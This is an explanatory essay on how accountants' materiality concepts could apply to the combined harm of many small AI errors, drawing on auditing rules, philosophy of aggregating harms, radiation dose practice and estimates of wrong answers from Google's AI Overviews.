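# When Many Small AI Errors Add Up to Material Harm

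## What materiality means and why accountants add up small errors

Accountants call an error, or a set of errors, material when it is large or important enough to change what a reasonable user of the information would decide. The books of a large company nearly always contain some mistakes, so auditors, the outside accountants who check the books, use materiality to identify the mistakes that make the accounts misleading. The difficult cases are mistakes that are harmless individually but do a good deal of harm together.

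Anyone who runs an AI system at scale meets the same awkward cases. In an invented example with round figures, an insurer's AI system decides 10 million claims a year and gets 99.5% of them right. The other 50,000 are wrong denials, each of which costs a plan member $100 on average if nobody corrects it. One such mistake would hardly make the insurer's managers rethink the system, but 50,000 uncorrected mistakes would cost members $5 million a year. The 99.5% accuracy rate doesn't show whether that is too much.

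### Two definitions without a number in them

A misstatement is a difference between what a financial statement reports and what the accounting rules require. A company that records $3 million of January sales in December has misstated December's revenue by $3 million. Whether that misstatement is material depends on the people who read the accounts.

Two definitions of materiality are standard in the United States. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes the accounting rules for US companies, held in 1980 that a misstatement is material if correcting it would probably have "changed or influenced" the judgment of a reasonable person relying on the report. For securities law, the Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see it as having significantly altered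 the "total mix" of information available. In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the securities regulator, treat the two definitions as the same in substance.

Both definitions depend on a person making a decision, and neither sets a numerical threshold. Some companies and auditors used one anyway. Their best-known rule of thumb treated an item misstated by less than 5% as immaterial, unless the misstatement involved something egregious, such as self-dealing by senior management.

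### Why the SEC's staff rejected the 5% rule

The bulletin opens with a company that finds several misstatements in its year-end accounts. Together they overstate net income by 4% and earnings per share by two cents, also 4%. No single item in the accounts is off by more than 5%. Management and the independent auditor therefore conclude that the errors are immaterial and the accounting is permissible.

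The staff reject this reasoning. Their bulletin is guidance, not a Commission rule, but it sets out how they apply the disclosure laws. They accept 5% as a first step, since a small deviation can support a preliminary assumption that nothing is badly wrong. But they say the analysis cannot stop there, and that exclusive reliance on any numerical threshold "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

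In 1980, FASB considered issuing numerical guides to materiality but declined because it believed that only people with all the facts could judge it. The percentages in use at the time also varied. Official guidelines for particular disclosures ranged from 1% to 10%, and while one study suggested that a rule of thumb of 5% to 10% of net income was widely used, another found no uniformity among auditors. Materiality is also defined by what would affect a reader's decision, and a percentage captures only one of the things that might, since an error well under 5% could still turn a loss into a profit.

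Management in the SEC staff's case had also gone through the accounts item by item. The staff say companies and auditors should first ask whether each misstatement is material on its own. If it is, it remains material even if another error offsets it. They should then add together all the misstatements that affect a given subtotal or total, and ask whether the sum makes the accounts misleading.

Accountants add up small errors because a limit on the size of each error doesn't limit the total, since there can be any number of errors. If a company reports income of $100 million and its accounts contain ten separate $1 million errors that all inflate income, each error is only 1% of reported income and passes a 5% test. Together, they overstate income by $10 million, or 10% of the reported figure. Investors buy and sell based on that figure, without seeing the ten entries behind it.

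The combined error in the opening case is 4%, which is still under 5%, and the staff never declare it material. They object that the percentages alone could not settle whether it was.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

Developers often measure an AI system's accuracy with a per-item benchmark, a test that scores answers one by one and gives the share that are right. For example, *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) tests AI agents on filling in workpapers, the documents in which auditors record their checks. Each task counts as a strict success or a failure. The reliability figures cover eight independent runs and are averages across tasks.

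A score of this kind is a good way to compare two models, but it gives only the frequency of errors. To know what the errors add up to, an operator also needs the volume, which is the number of times people use the system for the task in a stated period. At the same 99.5% accuracy, an insurer with 1,000 claims a year would issue five wrong denials, while one with 10 million would issue 50,000.

A pass-or-fail score also omits severity, because it gives every failure the same weight. The insurer's average of $100 could come from 50,000 members who each lose about $100, or from 500 members who lose $10,000 each while the other 49,500 lose nothing. Accuracy is 99.5% and the total loss is $5 million in both cases, but a regulator would probably treat them differently.

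Nor does the score show whether the errors are related. Fifty thousand unconnected slips would scatter across members and months. If one fault produced them all, say a misread clause in a policy, they would fall on one kind of claim, and a single repair would stop them. The failures in *FinancialAuditBench* have something of this pattern. When auditors compared the agents' workpapers with reference versions that human auditors had completed, they found four recurring kinds of error:

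- Agents changed one part of a workpaper without following the effects elsewhere, for instance by adding figures to a table that did not belong in the column total.
- They retrieved too little information.
- They weighed sources badly, for instance by checking receivables against a cash report that the client had prepared when they should have used a bank statement.
- They were reluctant to leave an item open.

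A recurring error is a reason to look for a common cause, though it does not prove there is one. An average across tasks does not show that an error recurs, and people found the recurrence only by reading the work.

### Matching the auditor's terms to an AI system

Four auditing terms have fairly direct counterparts for an AI system. An auditor measures a misstatement, which is a flaw in a report, by the gap between the reported figure and the correct one. The AI terms mostly concern harm instead, because a wrong denial is an act that costs somebody money.

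| Auditor's term | Term for an AI system | What it means for the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Overall materiality | Overall tolerance | The largest total harm from errors that those responsible accept in a stated period |
| Performance materiality | Working tolerance | A lower limit for use in testing, which leaves room for undetected errors |
| Clearly trivial | Clearly trivial | So small that errors of this size could not matter even when added together |
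| Projected misstatement | Projected error | The best estimate of total error in everything a sample stands for, as opposed to the errors found in the sample |

"Clearly trivial" is a much stricter standard than "not material". One wrong denial of $100 is not material to the insurer, but it is not clearly trivial either, because 50,000 of them add up to $5 million.

### How far others have carried the method over

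Several groups have already borrowed from financial auditing, and most took its structure. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Lange and colleagues, 2024) describes an audit with an independent auditor, public criteria, documentary evidence and a formal opinion. The paper develops this framework for a New York City law that requires bias audits of hiring software. It also keeps the phrase "material misstatement" but applies it to the evidence a company submits, so the auditor checks whether that evidence is wrong in a way that matters. None of the paper's 14 criteria for the New York law caps the number of wrong decisions a hiring tool may make. The law provides no basis for such a cap, since a tool does not have to pass its audit to comply.

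*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four assurance levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. The levels reflect how confident a reader can be in the auditor's conclusions. At the top level, auditors could rule out "materially significant deception" by the company. This confidence is valuable, but it doesn't determine how much error is acceptable. An auditor could be quite certain that a system makes 50,000 errors a year and still have no basis for calling that too many.

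The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which governs how auditors carry out this work, defines a materiality threshold as the point beyond which deviations or misstatements, "individually or aggregated", would reasonably affect the auditor's findings. Accountants likewise assess errors both singly and together. Auditors must state the threshold in their report, in qualitative or quantitative terms, and their procedures must cover algorithmic systems. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Audits Right?*, read the regulation as also requiring sampling methods to take account of the threshold.

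Auditors use a familiar threshold of 5%. EY's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) treats a problem as material if a control worked properly for less than 95% of the period, if there was an "actual or projected error of more than 5%", or if there was some other material qualitative variance. EY used the same test for Google's app store in the audit report published by Google (2025). Because the test includes qualitative variance, it avoids the exclusive reliance on a percentage that the SEC's staff condemned. But the 5% is a rate that EY applies to one legal obligation at a time, so it does not limit total harm. For the insurer, a 5% limit would permit 500,000 wrong denials a year, ten times as many as its system makes.

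EY's samples are small for this purpose too. When it relies on tests of several controls, EY draws as few as 25 items from a large population, and it may draw up to 60 when it has less other evidence. About 88% of random samples of 25 claims would contain none of the insurer's errors. EY explains that it tests whether an attribute is present or absent, in populations with no monetary balances to add up. That is reasonable for checking, for example, whether a platform has a working contact point. But a wrong denial involves an amount of money, so the insurer's case is better suited to the methods auditors use for monetary balances.

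EY gave no opinion on the algorithms themselves, on the ground that they may not operate consistently or with appropriate precision. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found similar disclaimers from KPMG and Deloitte and called the statement a white flag. In Holznagel's view, a suspicion that an algorithm behaves inconsistently is a reason to test it.

Commentators disagree about what went wrong. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, blame the method. Financial auditors check that a control exists and works at the moment they look. That suits a ledger, where a control that works today will work tomorrow unless somebody changes it, but it is much less suited to a recommender system that interacts with its users. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, thinks that the structure was sound but that auditors lacked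 criteria for how an algorithm should behave. Brown has a stake in this defence, as a co-author of the framework for hiring software and an employee of BABL AI, a company that sells such audits. Even so, Brown concedes that the questions of materiality and sample size, for systems whose outputs vary from run to run, "do not yet have settled answers". The insurer falls somewhere between the two positions, because its claims resemble ledger entries, each with an amount and a correct decision, but the system that decides them may change with every update to the model.

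One related line of research does start from a numerical tolerance for AI errors. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026), "auditing" means checking individual decisions, and the aim is to check enough of them to keep the rate of unchecked errors below a target. That rate is the number of unchecked errors, whatever their dollar amounts, divided by either all the system's errors or all its decisions. The choice of denominator matters a great deal when errors are rare. With a 10% target, dividing by errors would let through 5,000 of the insurer's 50,000 wrong denials. Dividing by decisions would allow a million, far more than the system produces, so nobody would need to check anything.

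Accountants set a limit on total harm, divide it up, take samples, and then judge the sum of the errors. Nobody appears to have applied this whole sequence to the errors of an AI system, so the matches in the table are only a proposal.

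## Deciding which errors count and whether their harms can be added

Accountants can add up misstatements in dollars, but the operator of an AI system has to choose a unit before setting any limit. An "error" can mean a wrong output, a wrong output that somebody relied on, or the harm that followed, and each definition gives a different total.

### Outputs, reliance and harm

Suppose the insurer's system wrongly denies a claim for a $100 scan. The denial is a wrong output as soon as the system issues it. The member relies on it if they take it as correct and either pay the bill or cancel the scan. The harm is the lost $100, or the illness that a cancelled scan would have caught. If a clerk spots the mistake before the letter goes out, the output is still wrong, but nobody relies on it and the member isn't harmed. People rely on most wrong denials, because a denial takes effect unless someone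 steps in. Users rely on a smaller share of a chatbot's wrong answers, since they may ignore an answer or know better.

Wrong outputs are the easiest of these to count and harms are the hardest. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) considered a standard against damaging falsehoods, but preferred one based on what the AI system said. To establish damage, an evaluator would have to trace events well beyond the statement, which is expensive, and would still miss people who never realised they had been deceived. This is a good reason to judge single statements by whether they are true. A tolerance, however, limits a total, which an operator can estimate by following up a sample of cases. A limit on wrong outputs would also ignore severity, just as a pass-or-fail score does. The insurer should therefore state its tolerance as harm, and use the counts of outputs and reliance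 to estimate that harm.

Even a plain count of wrong outputs depends heavily on the definition. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, put the same 90 prompts to several models many times over and had another model label each response. For two small models whose weights anyone can download, Broadwater then worked out the expected failures per 100,000 responses under three definitions:

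| Definition of failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: harmful responses only | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| Medium: also responses that do not explicitly refuse a harmful request | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| Broad: also gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

Every row is based on the same responses. Gemma almost never produced gibberish but failed to refuse about 14% of the time, while GPT-OSS nearly always refused but produced gibberish about 6% of the time. Depending on the definition of an error, Gemma is either two and a half times or eleven times as bad as GPT-OSS.

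All three definitions count outputs, since nobody acted on the responses. Gibberish would be unlikely to help anyone commit fraud, although it would be a failure for a customer who needed an answer. Some of the medium failures may also have been harmless, because under Broadwater's labelling rules a safe, academic answer to a harmful request still counts as a failure if it contains no explicit refusal. An operator should write the definition before seeing any results, because afterwards it is tempting to choose the one that gives the lowest number.

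The error rate also depends on whether an evaluator counts falsehoods per claim, per word, per question or per conversation. Evans and colleagues point out that a developer judged on falsehoods per claim has an incentive to make the system state many obvious truths. If an assistant makes 100 claims and two are false, its rate is 2%. If it adds 100 obvious truths such as "Paris is in France" to the same answers, the rate falls to 1%, but its users have still read two falsehoods. One advantage of limiting the total number of falsehoods is that padding cannot lower it.

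A more refined method is to score each claim for accuracy from 0 to 1 and average the scores. Evans and colleagues worry that many half-truths could then easily outweigh a clear lie. One remedy they suggest is to measure how bad a claim is by raising (1 − accuracy) to a power, *a*, so that a larger *a* puts more weight on blatant falsehoods. If *a* is 1, two half-truths with an accuracy of 0.5 are as bad as one outright lie. If *a* is 3, it takes eight. But for any value of *a*, enough half-truths will outweigh the lie. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether that is ethically acceptable.

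### Whether small harms can outweigh a grave one

Financial losses are fairly easy to add. The insurer could compensate its members for their combined loss of $5 million by paying out $5 million. The total is correct as a sum of money, but it does not show how much each loss matters, since losing $100 harms a poor household more than a rich one.

Wrong denials do other kinds of harm too. One member spends an hour on the phone, another has a bad night, and a third goes without treatment and dies. The argument for adding these up runs as follows:

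1. Each small harm counts for something.
2. Equal harms to different people count equally.
3. So enough small harms outweigh a grave harm to one person.

The best-known support for the claim that small harms count comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagined a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. At first, each torturer turns a switch a thousand times on one victim's machine. No single turn is noticeable to the victim, but together they cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer the same agony, yet no torturer has made any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit held that the torturers all still act wrongly because of what they do together. A harm can therefore be too small to notice without being what auditors call "clearly trivial".

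Parfit's example doesn't fit the insurer's case well, because each of his victims suffers the total of many small harms. When 50,000 members each lose an hour, nobody loses 50,000 hours. The torturers are therefore a good argument for adding up harms to one person, but a much weaker one for adding harms across people.

John Taurek's *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) accepts that one person's loss matters as much as another's, but denies that different people's losses combine, since a crowd of people with mild headaches does not contain anyone with a migraine. This view has consequences that are hard to accept. Taurek was willing to flip a coin between saving one stranger and saving five. An insurer reasoning this way would have no reason to fix a fault that hits 50,000 members before one that costs each affected member the same amount but hits only five.

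Alastair Norcross took the opposite position in *Comparing Harms* (1997), accepting that enough mild headaches would be worse than one person's death. Norcross argued that one death is less bad than enough slightly lesser injuries, that those injuries are less bad than a larger number of still milder ones, and so on down to headaches. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step is wrong or deny that "worse than" carries over from one step to the next. Norcross also pointed out that a national speed limit of 50 miles an hour would save many lives, yet most people oppose it simply because they want to arrive sooner.

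The speed-limit example is weaker than it looks. Each driver gets the convenience and bears a small share of the risk, so a higher limit may be in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be hurt. That doesn't show that someone may let a particular person die to spare strangers a headache. The argument by small steps is harder to answer, though many people find its conclusion so implausible that they would rather doubt one of the steps.

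In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician, Jones, trapped in a television transmitter room and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free Jones only by cutting off a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thought they should do it at once, however many people are watching. Frances Kamm argued similarly in *Morality, Mortality* (1993) that someone choosing which of two people to save from death should not base the choice on whether it would also cure a third person's sore throat.

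Both stopped short of Taurek's position and allowed numbers to count when the harms are close enough in seriousness, so that saving many people from paralysis might come before saving one from death. Alex Voorhoeve developed this into a general view in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), with a test for what is close enough. Roughly, a lesser harm is relevant if a person could permissibly save themselves from it instead of saving a stranger from the greater harm. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so headaches do not count against a death. But a person may well be permitted to save the use of their own legs instead of a stranger's life, in which case paralysis does count.

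Any such line causes problems, however, because seriousness comes in fine gradations. Suppose that a lost leg is close enough to death to count against it, and a broken wrist is close enough to a lost leg, but a broken wrist is too far from death. Then enough lost legs outweigh one death, and enough broken wrists outweigh all those lost legs, yet no number of broken wrists outweighs the death. If a rescuer can help only one of these groups, each choice is worse than one of the others. Voorhoeve accepted that the right choice between two groups may depend on which other groups one could save instead, which critics regard as irrational.

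An operator can make progress without settling this dispute. Norcross, Scanlon, Kamm and Voorhoeve could all accept adding up harms of similar seriousness, which is most of what setting a tolerance requires. They disagree about whether many small harms can outweigh a grave one. An operator who combines all harms into a single severity score has sided with Norcross, probably without noticing, and has also had to decide how many lost hours equal a lost life.

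### How radiation protection dealt with tiny doses

Radiation protection specialists faced a practical version of the problem long before AI. They measure a person's dose in sieverts, a unit that accounts for how much biological damage different kinds of radiation do. They add up the doses of everyone in a group to get a "collective dose", in man-sieverts. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose advice underlies most national rules, puts the risk of a fatal cancer at about 5% per sievert.

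If 10 million people each receive a hundredth of a millisievert, the collective dose is 100 man-sieverts. Multiplying that by a 5% risk of death per sievert gives an apparent toll of five deaths, although each person's own risk is one in two million.

*The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (ICRP Publication 103, 2007) advises against this calculation. The commission still assumes that risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level, and this assumption is what allows doses to be added together. But it considers that predicting cancer deaths from trivial doses to large populations "is not reasonable and should be avoided". One reason is that biologists and epidemiologists are unlikely ever to confirm the proportional model beyond doubt below about 100 millisieverts, so the prediction hides large uncertainties. ICRP also says that people tend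 to drop the caveats when they quote the figures out of context.

The commission still adds individual doses into a collective dose to compare one protective measure with another, mostly for workers, and ICRP (2021) describes the collective dose as a valuable tool for that purpose. The commission says that anyone who reports a collective dose should state the range of individual doses and the period it covers. If individual doses differ by several orders of magnitude, ICRP advises splitting them into bands and reporting the population, average dose and uncertainty for each. If the expected number of cases is less than one, it says the assessor should note that the most likely number is zero.

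Others thought this conceded too much. Fairlie and Sumner (2000), in *In defence of collective dose*, had already objected to similar earlier proposals. They argued that if harm is proportional to dose, very small doses belong in the sum, and that assessing only individuals overlooks the risk to society. Beyea (2012), in *The scientific jigsaw puzzle*, called it one of the debate's biggest paradoxes that a risk can be minor for each person and still be a major concern for the whole population. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, reported a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calculation that an extra millisievert every year would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%. Few people would change their plans over that increase, but among a million people it would mean 3,500 more cancer deaths.

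Beyea suggests that risk analysts state the uncertainty by using the proportional model as their middle estimate, with bounds wide enough to cover rival theories. Beyea also answers those who think that doses below 100 millisieverts may do no harm, pointing out that the average person in a rich country receives about that much from medical scans alone over 40 years. A dose from a nuclear accident would be added to this, so for many people it would fall above the disputed range.

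In May 2025 the Trump administration called the proportional model "flawed" and told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to consider fixed limits instead. According to Pappas, the agency's 2026 proposal would drop the requirement to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, but it would keep the model because no alternative has enough support.

ICRP and its critics disagree about whether a tiny dose does any harm and how to report a number when nobody knows, not about whether small harms matter. The precedent is therefore less of a problem for the insurer than it first appears, because the insurer can check that a wrong denial cost a member $100, and its $5 million is a sum of observable losses. A company whose chatbot gives slightly bad dietary advice to 100 million people has a much weaker basis for adding up harms. It may know that very bad diets kill, but it has to guess whether a slightly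 worse one does anything. It would do well to follow ICRP by using the total to compare two versions of the chatbot, and publishing a prediction of deaths only with Beyea's wide bounds, if at all.

Five deaths among 10 million people are five grave harms, not 10 million small ones, even though each person had only a small chance of being among the five. If one wrong denial in 100,000 led to a death, the insurer's 50,000 wrong denials a year would cause one death every two years on average. Those deaths count as grave harms, however small the risk was to each member.

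### Harm that grows with the count, jumps or levels off

Multiplying the number of errors by an average harm works only when harm grows in proportion to the number of errors. The financial losses of the insurer's members grow this way, since twice as many wrong denials of the same kind cost them twice as much. Other harms, such as some of those from radiation, do not. The ICRP system treats cancer risk as rising steadily with dose, but the tissue damage that high doses cause appears only above a threshold.

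A reference source that many people rely on could have a threshold of this sort. An online encyclopedia with a few false entries is still useful. If AI-written errors become so common that readers have to check every entry elsewhere, it loses most of its value, because readers can't rely on even the true entries. Public trust in a service may collapse similarly after a series of mistakes that people had tolerated individually. The average harm per error is misleading in these cases, because the early errors do almost no harm and a later one does a great deal.

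The operator also has to know how close others have already brought the source to the threshold. A company that adds 1,000 false entries to an accurate encyclopedia may do little damage, but the same 1,000 could ruin one that other companies have already filled with errors. Beyea made much the same point about medical scans.

Harm can also level off as errors accumulate. Suppose that a help desk's AI gives wrong answers to customers at random, and that each customer stops trusting it after one wrong answer. With *k* customers and *n* wrong answers, the share who have lost trust is about 1 − e^(−n/k). With 20,000 customers and 50,000 wrong answers, that share is 92%. If the company halves the errors to 25,000, it is still 71%. An engineer who measured the effect of fixing a few hundred errors would see hardly any change and might conclude that the errors were harmless, even though nearly all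 the customers had already lost trust.

Operators will rarely know exactly how harm changes as errors accumulate, but they can usually tell whether it could jump or level off. If so, they should limit the number of errors to well below the point where trouble seems likely, rather than rely on a fixed estimate of the harm per error.

### Keeping a separate total for each grade of harm

The workable rule is to sort harms into a few grades, keep a separate total for each, and never merge the totals into one score. The insurer's list might look like this:

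| Grade of harm | What the insurer adds up | How the harm grows |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Dollars that members lose | In proportion to the count |
| Delayed care without lasting injury | Days of delay | Roughly in proportion, faster for urgent care |
| Lasting injury or death | People harmed, including expected cases from small risks | In proportion to the number of people at risk |
| Loss of trust in the insurer | Wrong denials in a period | Possibly a jump, then levelling off |

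A single wrong denial can count toward several totals. If a member pays $100 and also waits three weeks for a scan, the $100 should go in the total for money lost and the three weeks in the total for delay. Each total needs its own limit, and the system fails if it exceeds any of them, so low financial losses in a year cannot offset a high number of injuries.

Voorhoeve's test is a reasonable way to draw the lines. Two harms can share a grade if a person could decently choose to avoid the lesser one themselves rather than spare a stranger the greater one. The problem of fine gradations remains, since there will always be similar cases on either side of a line. The insurer can reduce this problem by having few grades, writing them down before testing, and moving doubtful cases up a grade. Within a grade, it should follow ICRP's practice with dose bands and report observed losses separately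 from extrapolated ones.

Norcross could fairly object that an insurer with a fixed budget still has to choose between preventing injuries and preventing money losses, and that every such choice implies an exchange rate, whether or not anyone writes it down. Suppose one version of the system would cost members $4 million and injure three of them, while another would cost $6 million and injure one. Managers who see separate totals have to decide for themselves whether sparing two people an injury is worth $2 million of other members' money. If they saw only a single score, whoever set the weights would have made that decision for them, possibly years earlier and with a different system in mind.

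## Turning an error rate into an estimate of total harm

An operator who has defined an error and sorted harms into grades can estimate the total for each grade by multiplying five numbers:

total harm = volume × share of uses where the error can occur × error rate × share not caught × average harm

The estimate of members' financial losses starts with the insurer's volume of 10 million claims a year. The insurer measured its 0.5% error rate across all claims, so the second factor is 100% and the system wrongly denies 50,000 claims a year. If appeals and staff checks catch 40% of these errors, 30,000 stay uncorrected. At $100 each, they cost members $3 million a year. The earlier figure of $5 million assumed that none were caught.

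Each factor has to be measured among the cases that remain after applying the previous ones. If the insurer denied 10% of its 10 million claims and measured errors only among those denials, the same 50,000 mistakes would be an error rate of 5%. An analyst who forgot the 10% denial rate and applied 5% to all 10 million claims would get 500,000 wrong denials, ten times too many.

The average harm should likewise be calculated only from errors that nobody caught. Members are more likely to appeal a large bill. If the denials that get corrected would have cost $400 each and the rest cost $100, the average over all wrong denials is $220. Multiplying 30,000 uncorrected denials by $220 gives $6.6 million, more than twice the real loss of $3 million.

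### How one study produced several totals

In April 2026 the *New York Times* published a test of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. At the newspaper's request, the AI startup Oumi ran Google searches for the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers. The overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model wrote them, and 91% of the time in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3.

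Other outlets used the 91% figure to estimate the total number of wrong answers. TechSpot rounded the error rate to one in ten, applied it to the roughly 5 trillion searches Google handles each year, and got more than 57 million wrong answers an hour. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* also based its estimate on all searches and gave a total of "tens of millions" an hour. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, assumed that only half of searches show an overview.

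| Outlet | Error rate | Searches with an overview | Wrong answers a year | Wrong answers an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechSpot | 10% | 100%, by implication | 500 billion | 57 million |
| Search Engine Land | 9% | 100%, by implication | 450 billion | 51 million |
| Chandler | 9% | 50% | 225 billion | 26 million |

The highest total is 2.2 times the lowest. Rounding 9% up to 10% explains a factor of 1.1, and leaving out the share of searches that show an overview explains the remaining factor of 2. The two higher totals both omit this share, so they count errors on searches that showed no overview and are too high even if everything else in them is right.

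The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Millions of Misinformation Answers Daily*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, contains another form of the same mistake. It applies an error rate of 9–15% to "search results" and gets "millions" of bad answers a day, whereas Chandler's arithmetic gives 616 million. The 9–15% range combines the results for two models and is not a margin of uncertainty. Google had already replaced the worse model.

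### How many searches show an overview

Other measurements support Chandler's 50% fairly well. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found overviews on 51.5% of a representative set of real users' queries in December 2025. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) gave July figures of 43% and 48% from Similarweb and Semrush, two companies that track search traffic.

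Lower figures come from earlier or different searches. Pew Research Center found AI summaries on 18% of searches in March 2025. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found overviews on 13.7% of 55,393 trending queries run in March and April 2026. Half of those queries were about sports, and most were bare keywords. Overviews appeared on 64.7% of the queries phrased as questions.

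The figure of 5 trillion searches a year is a minimum from March 2025. Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year* also mentioned an outside estimate of 5.9 trillion, and usage has grown since. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, told investors that searches hit a record during that summer's World Cup.

Companies more often publish user numbers, which are less useful here because one person may search once a month and another a thousand times. In July 2026, Pichai gave 950 million monthly users for the Gemini app and over 1 billion for AI Mode, Google's conversational search. For AI Overviews, PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* reported over 2.5 billion in May. User numbers do allow a rough check of estimates based on searches. If half of 5 trillion searches a year show an overview, 2.5 billion users see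 about 83 each a month, or just under three a day, which is believable.

The error rate of Google's overviews fell from 15% to 9% between October and February. But the share of searches with an overview, which Search Engine Roundtable put at 13% to 20% in July 2025, more than doubled over the next year. The overviews may therefore have become more accurate while producing more wrong answers in total.

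### Which of Google's objections survive

Google's spokesperson, Ned Adriance, said the study had "serious holes". Google objected that SimpleQA doesn't reflect what people search for and contains incorrect answers.

The first objection is sound. OpenAI built SimpleQA to be difficult, keeping a question only if at least one of four answers from its models was wrong (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). The topics are also odd. For example, 119 questions are about when various Colombian municipalities were founded (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025, *SimpleQA Verified*). Applying an error rate from questions like these to 2.5 trillion overviews would require some evidence that ordinary searches fail about as often.

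Ordinary searches are probably easier than SimpleQA questions, but that is a guess. SimpleQA leaves out questions whose answers change over time or are disputed, and people ask Google plenty of those. Oumi also counted an overview as correct if it answered the question, even if it got other details wrong. Search Engine Land described one overview that correctly gave former baseball player Dick Drago's age at death but got the date of his death wrong.

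Google is right that SimpleQA contains some incorrect answers, but they account for only part of the measured error rate. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the benchmark's questions are ambiguous or have an unreliable reference answer. If Google had wrongly lost a mark on every one of those, the true error rate would be about 6%, which would cut the total by a third but still leave more than 100 billion wrong answers a year.

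Haas and colleagues at Google found more faulty questions when they cleaned the set. At one stage they removed 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions (12%) because of ambiguities and conflicting sources. But they had already favoured questions that leading models got wrong, and a good model will fail a question with a wrong reference answer. The share of faulty questions in the original set is therefore probably lower than 12%.

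Google would have preferred the cleaned version. Oumi replied that each Gemini model's scores on the two sets are within about 3% of each other. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because Haas and colleagues made two changes that had opposite effects on scores. Correcting the questions and answers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4. Dropping questions that every leading model got right, to keep the test hard, then lowered it to 55.6. But the cleaned set is no closer to what people type into Google, because it still consists of difficult questions and Haas and colleagues designed it for models working without a search engine.

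Some of the coverage also cited a Google test in which Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time. The model answered without search in that test, so the figure doesn't apply to overviews.

Google could also have objected that the 91% covers only the overviews Oumi was able to assess. When a search showed no overview, Oumi tried again several times, and it dropped cases where it could not find the cited passage on the linked page. Oumi started with 4,326 questions, but its account does not include the final number. The grading also adds some error, because AI models did it with small checks by hand.

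Xu and colleagues used queries that people were actually searching for. They split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages contradicted 2.7% of them. This lower rate can't simply replace the 9% in the formula, because it is a rate per claim and because a cited page can itself be wrong. The average overview made 13 claims, so the 2,609 contradicted claims could have been spread over as many as 35% of the overviews or concentrated in far fewer.

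The definition of an error can change the rate much more than that. In 2024 Google reported policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview. That figure covered harmful or obscene content, so an error such as a wrong date would not have counted.

AI overviews give between 129 and 273 billion wrong answers a year, or 15 to 31 million an hour, if there are 5 to 5.9 trillion searches a year, overviews appear on 43% to 51.5% of them, and 6% to 9% of overviews are wrong. Chandler's total falls inside that range, but TechSpot's is well outside it. The estimate still depends on SimpleQA being representative of ordinary searches. If the error rate on ordinary searches were 1%, the total would be nearer 3 million an hour.

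### Wrong answers that nobody believed or that did no harm

All of these totals stop after the third factor. They count wrong answers on a screen, including those that people ignored.

Users probably catch few of these errors. Chandler cites a Pew survey in which people who saw an overview clicked on one of its links in only 1% of visits. Clicking would not always help, since Oumi found that the linked pages failed to fully support 56% of the correct answers in February, up from 37% in October. Some users will spot a mistake without clicking because they know the subject or the answer looks odd, but the Pew and Oumi figures don't measure how many.

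Severity is an even bigger gap in the estimate. One error the *Times* found was an overview that gave 1987, instead of 1986, as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. Hardly anyone would be worse off for believing that, while a wrong answer about a drug dose could kill someone. Without knowing how many errors are minor and how many are serious, no one can estimate the total harm from 225 billion wrong answers.

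People might also have found worse answers in ordinary search results, as The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* pointed out. The evidence is mixed. Xu and colleagues rated the sites that overviews cite as more credible on average than the other first-page results, but Grossman and colleagues found that AI search relied on less credible sources for high-stakes queries.

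### Medical notes where doctors rated the severity

Doctors increasingly use AI scribes, which listen to an appointment and draft the note for the patient's record. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) measured how common and how serious errors in these notes were. In a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts. They rated each kind of error they found by the risk to the patient if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

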